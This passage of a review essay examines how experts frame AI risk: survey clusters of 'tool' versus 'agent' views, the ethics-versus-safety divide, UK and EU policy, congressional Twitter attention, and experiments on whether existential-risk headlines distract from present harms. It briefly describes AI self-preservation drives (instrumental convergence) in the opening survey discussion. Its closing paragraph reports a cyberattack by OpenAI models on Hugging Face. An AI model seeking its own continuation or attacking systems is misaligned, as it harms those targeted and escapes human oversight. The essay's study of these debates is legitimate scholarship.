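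Across the whole sample, Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives towards self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. This is close to Schopmans's claim that experts disagree about what AI is and about what to do. But Field linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest, so many respondents must have held some views from each cluster.

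Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of those surveyed, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and people who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, though, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. Field also gave participants randomly chosen short texts, three warning about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how much their opinions changed. A short excerpt is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

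Field's clusters are weak evidence that researchers' opinions divide as the published frames do, because the survey included no statement about discrimination or other present harms. It therefore separates people who fear losing control of AI from everyone else. A critic of biased software and an engineer who wants faster progress could both land in the "tool" cluster, much as Baum counted both Crawford and Ng as presentists. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is closer to the critic's concern than to an engineer's complaint about speculation.

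The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered both kinds of harm. Experts judged 24 risks on the assumption that people take pragmatic steps against them, and still gave five a more than 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The list includes concerns from both camps. It is weaker evidence about individual experts' views, because the same list would appear if half of them feared inequality and the other half feared dangerous capabilities. Only a comparison of each expert's ratings across the risks could show whether individuals hold both concerns or the profession is divided.

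### Two camps or many

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the picture of two camps a caricature. They point out that both camps disagree internally and that many people fit neither, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and people outside rich countries. The divide doesn't match political loyalties either, since the left and the right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. The names "ethics" and "safety" are also misleading, because longtermism is a position in ethics, and a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is a matter of safety to the person arrested.

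Bristow and colleagues accept that the camps really do differ. In their account, the root disagreement is over how likely people are to build agents they cannot control. The camps also differ in values. One tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who already bear the most harm. Bristow and colleagues mainly worry about people treating these tendencies as membership of opposing teams. Political scientists call this sorting, and it leaves fewer people in the middle whom both sides trust.

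The network data support part of this objection. Half of the established authors had used both vocabularies, and ethics researchers did not form a tightly connected group. But Bristow and colleagues write about what people believe, whereas Roytburg and Miller measured whom they work with. Two researchers with nearly identical views may never meet because one publishes at FAccT and the other works at a safety lab. Under the sorting argument, this separation is a danger even where opinions overlap, because people who never collaborate have to rely on the stereotype. *Views on AI aren't binary* is also an essay without survey data, so it can show that intermediate positions exist but not how many people hold them.

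Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, started from the data without assuming any camps. They used a computer to group the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts into topics. Early versions of those topics guided 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people were interviewed both times. The paper defines a "frame" as any scheme that people use to interpret the world, which is looser than defining it as a problem with a cause and a remedy.

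They found three main debates. The first was over whether to build AI from rules written by experts or to let abilities emerge from large amounts of data. The second was over whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker, and the third was over whether to slow development down or speed it up. The debate over tools resembles the contrast between Field's two clusters, which is some evidence for the clusters because the two studies used such different methods.

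None of the three debates sets AI ethics against AI safety. In the debate over method, Anthis and colleagues list bias and existential risk together as reasons opponents give for distrusting systems that learn from data at scale. In the debate over speed, those who focused on harms such as racial bias, environmental damage and corporate power favoured caution, while people on the other side often declined to discuss morality. One participant considered his ethics already settled. Another said he stopped listening when anyone used a word like "catastrophic", so an auditor and an alignment researcher would have the same trouble getting him to listen.

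The interviewees were mostly managers, data scientists, engineers and researchers whom Anthis found through LinkedIn events, and half of them lived in the United States. They were not chosen to represent the profession, and few are likely to have had a stake in the dispute between the two research communities. The study also covered everything from vacuum cleaners to surgery, so a broader debate about speed could easily hide a dispute among specialists. Schopmans's rival experts may well be divided in the way their texts suggest, while most people who build AI argue about something else.

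## Whether expert frames change policy and public concern

Schopmans argues, in part, that how experts present AI affects what institutions do about it. Researchers can't test this causal claim directly, because nobody can observe what a government would have done if other experts had been more persuasive. They have instead reconstructed how officials reached particular decisions, checked whose attention to AI rises first, and shown people different headlines to see what they worry about afterwards.

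### A British turn and a European negotiation

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that favoured innovation. It received little attention, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity*. Ministers, journalists and the public had been trying out ChatGPT since Christmas, and discussion soon turned to AI as an existential threat. That November the government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and at about the same time set up a public body for AI safety. Using methods of policy analysis that emphasise the role of ideas, Cheung (2025) found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

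The timing suggests that the government was not carrying out an existing plan, because its white paper had set out a different approach only months earlier. It is harder to rule out that ChatGPT caused both the expert warnings and the policy. Ministers who had used the chatbot might have decided that their white paper was out of date whatever the experts said. Other governments were acting too. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the British summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports as the first international initiatives on generative AI, so some response would probably have come anyway.

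The frame does more to explain which response Britain chose. Britain founded an institute whose tests range from chemical, biological and cyber risks to manipulation and effects on society, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). A government alarmed by ChatGPT could instead have given its data-protection regulator more money and powers.

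Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, also reports that Britain moved away from AI safety in 2025, in line with new American priorities. AI systems had not become less capable, so new evidence about the danger probably doesn't explain the shift. The shift fits Haas's view that the distribution of power among states limits how far governments follow experts. But the institute survived and helps lead an international network of similar bodies. A frame may have its most lasting effect when it leads to a new organisation, because the staff keep working after ministers lose interest.

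*Solving AI ethics?* (Gamerdinger and Willers, 2025) examines how agreed principles become instructions, a less public stage of policymaking than the one in Schopmans's study of the European Commission. Early work by two EU advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, led experts in separate industries to negotiate what general principles meant for them. Gamerdinger and Willers studied the negotiations in insurance through interviews, internal documents and secondary data. They found that the structure of the process favoured a professional group with a recognised claim to expertise in both technology and ethics. This group "solved" AI ethics for the industry and strengthened its own position there.

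An insurer that has promised to treat customers fairly still has to decide whether a model may charge people more because of where they live. Someone who can discuss both fairness and pricing models is well placed to get the job of deciding.

Internal documents are valuable here because they don't depend on anyone's memory. If the group had merely claimed credit afterwards, documents from the time would probably show other people doing the work. The evidence also counts against the view that politicians used ethics as cover for what they already wanted and the experts just went along. But because Gamerdinger and Willers studied only one industry, they cannot easily rule out that this profession was gaining influence in insurance anyway.

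The insurance case also makes it harder to say what it means for a frame to win. After the EU adopted the language of ethics, authority went to the people who could make that language usable, who were not necessarily those who first raised the ethical questions.

### Who leads whom on Twitter

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used far more data, but studied the public's influence on politicians rather than experts' influence. The data run from January 2017 to December 2019 and include 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (mainly economic growth), ethics (including bias, transparency, rights and safety) and competition (mainly with China). A message could count under more than one frame.

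Schiff first asked whether members of Congress tweet more about AI in weeks when the public does. The table shows how many extra congressional tweets accompanied a rise of one standard deviation in public tweeting, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a busy one. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none.

| Frame | Average congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
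|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special role on ethics. The contrast between innovation and ethics is uncertain. The p-values imply a standard error of just under 0.2 tweets for each of the two estimates of public influence. The estimates differ by 0.20 tweets, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.26 if they are independent. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, too few to show whether the public influences them more on one frame than on the other.

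These comparisons are also within a single week, so they can't show who moved first. For that, Schiff used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each group's attention from everyone's attention in the previous two weeks. For Congress, it has this form:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the numbers of messages about AI from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the week. If c₁ or c₂ differs from zero, earlier public tweets help to predict congressional ones, even after controlling for earlier messages from Congress and the newspaper. The public tweets did help, and accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention to AI. Congress had no such influence on the public.

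A lead like this counts against the idea that the public was merely repeating Congress, but it doesn't prove that the public's tweets caused anything. If a company announces a new AI system on a Monday, enthusiasts will tweet about it that day, while a senator's staff may need a week to draft something. The public would lead even if nobody in the senator's office had read the tweets. Schiff warns that outside events could explain some of the results.

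The most interesting result for Schopmans's question is that ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years. Public tweets don't explain this rise, because the share of them about ethics grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent in that time. Experts on algorithmic bias may have drawn Congress's attention to ethics, but so may news stories about privacy or face recognition. Schiff had no separate data on experts, and people who tweet with #AI probably include many experts and companies as well as ordinary members of the public. The study also had no frame for existential risk. Tweeting takes a politician almost no effort, so a link between tweets is weak evidence about laws.

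### The distraction argument

Many people who work on AI's present harms think that the existential-risk frame does affect policy, and for the worse. Loi and colleagues make this case in their AlgorithmWatch paper. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. People who reason as longtermists will rank extinction above any present harm, because they multiply even a small probability by an enormous number of future lives.
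3. Such people have gained a large share of the money and of the access to lawmakers.
4. Some of what they gained would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms.
5. Therefore, present harms get less attention and money than they would if the existential-risk frame had less influence.

For the third step, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also mention its fellowship programme, which in 2022 placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and argue that the papers' speculative claims hinder regulation of the harms AI already causes. As signs of political influence, they cite a 2023 speech in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning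 about extinction, and SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft.

These examples show access to policymakers, but not what that access displaced. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is hard to reconcile with his manifesto, since it argues for faster development.

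The second step depends on arithmetic. If ten trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any present reform could. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are subjective judgements and that such calculations leave no proper place for rights or dignity. These are serious objections to longtermism, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An official with no interest in the far future could still think reducing that risk was worth a budget, provided the 1 percent was believable.

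Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from popular sources, including a *Nature* editorial. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies to focus public debate on future risks.
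- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check their examples.

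Swoboda and colleagues find most of the claims unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt that attention is fixed, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider ineffective.

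This is a good reply to anyone who says politicians have abandoned present harms. It is weaker against the fifth step above, which compares what present harms get with what they would have got otherwise. Funding for AI ethics could grow every year and still grow more slowly than it would have without competition from existential risk. ChatGPT probably increased interest in every kind of AI risk, which could have hidden such a loss. Swoboda and colleagues also say the British summit's emphasis on existential risk was to be expected, since climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That may justify the emphasis, but a proponent of the distraction argument would count the summit as an example of distraction.

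### What headlines do to public concern

The argument's claim about public opinion is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the online platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

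Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

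The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
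| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about existential risk distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those immediate risks should fall. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, and after adjustment the fall was just short of significance at the 5 percent level. The larger Study 3 found a slight rise in the same rating, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Participants also consistently thought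 AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but a large distraction effect from a handful of headlines looks unlikely. Months of news coverage might have a larger effect. A bigger problem is that participants who become more worried about extinction can rate it higher without rating any other risk lower, so the ratings don't force the choice that the distraction argument is about. The first two studies also included a ranking, but Hoes and Gilardi base their main test on the ratings. Asking people to divide $100 among different AI risks would test the argument more directly.

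Even then, public concern is different from funding or lawmakers' time. A foundation with a fixed budget has to turn some applicants away, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. Because the two research communities mostly work apart, a grant to one is unlikely to pay for much of the other's work. Money and access can also shift without any change in public opinion, as with Open Philanthropy's grants and the fellow in Senator Heinrich's office. To test the fourth step of the argument, researchers could compare how much money or time particular funders and committees gave to present harms before and after they took up existential risk, preferably alongside similar funders and committees that never took it up.

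### The United States in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, in posts reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement does not show that he had accepted the experts' warnings, since ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…* (2026) gives the force's stated purpose as keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. An "AI Force" was also in the news by 20 September, when *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reported polling that put Republican opposition to data centres at 47 percent. Trump had other reasons to act, including a July cyberattack by OpenAI models on the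 company Hugging Face and calls for oversight from the heads of AI companies. None of these reports traces the task force to a particular group of experts.
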